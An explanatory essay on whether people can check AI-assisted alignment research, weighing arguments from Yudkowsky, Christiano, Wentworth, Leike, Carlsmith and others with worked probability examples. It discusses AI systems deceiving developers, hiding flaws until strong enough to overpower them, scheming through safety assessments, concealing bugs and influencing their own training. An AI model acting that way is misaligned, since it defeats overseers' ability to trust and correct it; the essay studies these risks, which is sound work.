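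Yudkowsky argues that developers have to train an AI at a level of capability where its mistakes are survivable, then rely on the results at a level where they are not. Some problems may first appear at the dangerous level, because an AI can't realistically try to overpower its developers until it is strong enough to succeed. Others may appear earlier but stay hidden. Lacking better evidence, he guesses that deliberate deception would appear about midway through the sequence of problems, so about half of them would emerge only after AI systems had become able to hide them.

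Most oversight doesn't require understanding all of a plan's effects, which is Yudkowsky's standard for a check. A program that stops an agent from spending more than $100 works without anyone predicting what the agent will buy. Machine-checked proofs let people accept mathematics that they could not have produced. But both checks work because it is enough to verify a narrow, precise property, and nobody has identified such a property for an act that reshapes the world.

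### Flaws that buyers do not notice

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no incentive to fix these flaws because buyers overlook them. Wentworth expects the same problem with alignment work that people delegate to AI, because people do not know exactly what they want or what to look for.

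The discussion below his post includes a case where a flaw stays hidden even after the project fails. A hundred workers each make one part of a product, which works only if every part does. If each worker succeeds 99 percent of the time, the product works 37 percent of the time. A failure is obvious to everyone, but it raises the probability that a particular worker made a mistake from 1 percent to only 1.6 percent.

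A commenter in the same discussion distinguishes such difficulties from those in complexity theory, where people can at least describe a procedure that would solve a hard problem with enough computing power. Nobody can write down such a procedure for choosing the refrigerator that best serves a person's long-term values.

Household goods are good evidence that people miss flaws, but weak evidence that they miss dangerous ones. A keyboard that strains the wrist is still usable, and its owner is better off with it than with no keyboard. Wentworth's argument supports the fourth premise only if flaws in alignment work do much more damage than flaws in a keyboard. He thinks there is a significant probability that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI, though he does not expect this to work in the usual case.

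### Assessing the next AI system

Bowkis and colleagues describe a task that is both hard to check and dangerous to get wrong. In the research programme they consider, each generation of AI agents helps people study the next and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. If the estimate is too high, a developer may release a dangerous system, which then helps assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume the agents doing the research are not scheming, so the problem does not depend on sabotage.

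Because a direct test would be too dangerous, researchers rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the new system.

Suppose a test gives the right answer about a system 80 percent of the time, and reviewers interpret the test correctly 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the reviewers' conclusion is right 74 percent of the time and provides about 0.17 bits of information about the system. Even perfect reviewing would raise this only to 0.28 bits, the most the test can provide. Careful checks of the code and data therefore cannot make up for a test that is a poor proxy.

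Someone also has to combine the results, which may share a flaw, as in the earlier example of ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two are correlated. Suppose each of three experiments misleads researchers half the time. If the experiments were independent, all three would mislead one time in eight. If the number of misleading experiments is always odd, any two still look independent, but all three mislead one time in four.

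An agent could select a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its selection. The pattern of errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every result that assumed it could not do so becomes unreliable at the same time.

### Evidence that checking is easier than doing

Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every area of research and development. He also rejects the idea that safety depends on a pivotal act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risks convincingly. If he is right, people may never need a single huge plan that nobody can check.

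Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments before it. For instance, researchers can study deception before AI systems are capable enough for it to be catastrophic. But he also thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures will not force them to solve it in time. He expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions.

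Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the same principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He notes that football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. His example from academic research is the NeurIPS experiment. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12, yet two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77 percent of decisions.

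These figures show that reviewing takes little effort, but they don't show that it reveals much. The committees agreed only 12 percentage points more often than they would have by chance, and one committee's decision provided about 0.08 of the 0.77 bits of information needed to determine the other's. Leike also cites 94 percent agreement about which papers deserved special presentation. If that figure includes the papers neither committee picked, random choices would have agreed about as often, because the committees picked so few.

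Christiano and Wentworth can therefore both be right. A check may take a hundredth of the effort of the work and still miss the flaw that matters. Christiano's claim is about the effort of checking compared with doing the work, while the objection from Ashby's law is about how much information the check provides.

AI assistance can make verdicts more informative. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike points out that confirming a bug that a model has reported is much easier for a person than finding it unaided. This helps with the bugs that the model reports, but not with those it misses or conceals.

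Leike also names exceptions to his principle. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot measure the ingredients without expensive equipment, and the market is often full of poor products. Deliberately hidden flaws may be much harder to find than accidental ones. If a reviewer cannot safely run code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. This last exception supports the fourth premise, because people forbid a test run when they fear what the code might do.

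### High stakes with easy checks, and the reverse

The link between stakes and uncheckability has many exceptions in both directions:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **High stakes** | Whether a proof about a reactor's shutdown program is valid; whether a software fix blocks a known attack on a hospital | Whether a new AI system is safe to release; whether a pension reform is wise |
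| **Low stakes** | Whether 83 times 97 is 8,051; whether a picture contains a bus | Which of two poems is better; whether a mechanic replaced a part that still worked |

Someone who knows nothing about reactors can use a proof checker to confirm the proof about the shutdown program. An engineer can check the software fix by running the attack on a test copy of the hospital's system before and after the repair. Both checks are quick, although lives may depend on the results.

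Each check covers only part of what the people responsible need to know. The proof does not show that the reactor's sensors work, and repeating the attack does not show that the fix blocks other attacks or leaves the rest of the software intact. Some parts of a dangerous task can therefore be easy to check while others are hard, so it is more useful to sort the parts by how hard they are to check than to sort whole tasks that way.

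### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. They evaluate "number go up" research by a measurement, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, they must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they can correct their mistakes with further experiments and mathematics. They can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the future, only by thinking and arguing about it.

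Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker record with conceptual research, where disagreements persist. He does not count a new theory as conceptual research if experiments can test it. Relativity, for example, changed physicists' basic concepts, but it made predictions that they could compare with observations.

Alignment research includes all three kinds. Carlsmith expects the empirical part to be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, and so a good candidate for automation. AI systems could then run many experiments on ways to evaluate the conceptual part. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without needing major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

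He also notes that someone who reads a colleague's paper often has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, while someone who reads an AI's paper may have only the text. This weakens one of Leike's arguments, that human researchers could not convince one another if alignment research were not easier to evaluate than to produce. Human researchers can rely partly on what they know about the author.

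Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) describes two ways to get trustworthy conceptual work from AI. In one, philosophers pick the AI systems that reason best, those systems judge the next generation, and so on. In the other, which Carl Shulman suggested, developers build several systems that form beliefs in different ways, and put philosophical questions to whichever system does best on verifiable ones. The first plan could pass the philosophers' shared mistakes on to later generations. The second depends on skill at verifiable questions carrying over to philosophical ones.

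### Alignment research, part by part

Sorting the parts of alignment research by the checks available gives a mixed picture:

| Part of the work | Available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Run the code and review it | Whether the experiment measures the right thing |
| Reducing a measured kind of misbehaviour | Measure again on new cases | Whether other misbehaviour also falls |
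| Detecting a flaw that researchers planted in a model | Compare the findings with what they planted | Whether natural flaws resemble planted ones |
| Proving a theorem about an oversight protocol | Use a proof checker | Whether real judges and AI systems fit the assumptions |
| Judging how much a proxy reveals | Compare with earlier models | Whether the next model resembles them |
| Combining the evidence into a safety assessment | Argue about it | Whether the evidence shares a hidden flaw |

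The first four parts are largely checkable and probably take up most of the hours. But the questions they leave open arise again in the last two, where researchers decide what all the results mean for the next system.

The checkable parts also require judgment. Bowkis and colleagues cite automated red teaming, in which agents try to provoke a model into misbehaving. The agents must decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the responses. A reviewer can confirm that the code ran correctly without noticing that the agents looked for the wrong behaviour.

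Leike's more recent assessment fits this division. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports large improvements during 2025 in automated auditing, in which one model tries to make another misbehave and a third judges the result. But his team at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although these were a focus of its oversight research for much of the year.

Leike lists several research areas where a score called "performance gap recovered" measures progress. Suppose a weak supervisor answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and a strong model trained on the correct answers reaches 80 percent. If the strong model reaches 75 percent when it learns only from the weak supervisor, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. Researchers need the correct answers to calculate the score, so they cannot use it directly on questions that nobody can answer.

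Leike is still optimistic because he thinks people only need to build an AI that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. People could read and understand its work, and it could take on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that reading the work is enough, because even human experts systematically misjudge what such evidence means.

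### Which disagreements are empirical

Researchers could settle some of these disputes by experiment. To test Wentworth's claim about everyday goods, they could choose 50 products at random, investigate each thoroughly and record the flaws that buyers had missed. This would take a lot of work but no new methods.

Researchers could also measure how well people evaluate AI-written alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of test cases with known answers: tasks that experts can judge easily but other people cannot, and research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. Researchers could use these cases to estimate how much information a reviewer's verdict carries, with and without AI help. If the estimate stayed steady as models improved, it would support Christiano and Leike, and if it fell towards zero, it would support Wentworth.

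Experiments can also investigate the causes of current misbehaviour. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports an impression that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes today's misalignment mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. Developers could test this explanation by training copies of a model with better and worse grading on tasks whose answers they know, then comparing how the copies behave on other tasks.

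It is harder to establish whether dangerous problems appear early. If a remedy for deception in small models kept working in much larger ones, that would support Christiano's view. A new problem in a larger model would show that earlier experiments had missed something. But even if researchers find no new problems, some may still appear at the next level of capability, as Yudkowsky fears.

Safety assessments have a similar limit. Developers can record a prediction about each new system and later compare it with the system's behaviour. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten correct predictions in a row would rule out only error rates above 26 percent, and ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300. Even then, developers might count a prediction of safety as correct when the system had schemed successfully.

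The remaining dispute is whether people can avoid relying on an assessment they cannot check. A developer can refuse to release a system when the evidence is unclear. Yudkowsky thinks this only delays the disaster, because another developer will build a similar system within a few years. In Ashby's game, rejection would then no longer lead to a safe outcome. Christiano agrees that stopping powerful AI development would be difficult, but considers government restrictions much more achievable than Yudkowsky does. Carlsmith doubts that a long global pause is likely, but thinks even a little extra time would be valuable. How much time there is depends on what governments and companies decide, and better verification can influence their decisions only by giving them clearer evidence.
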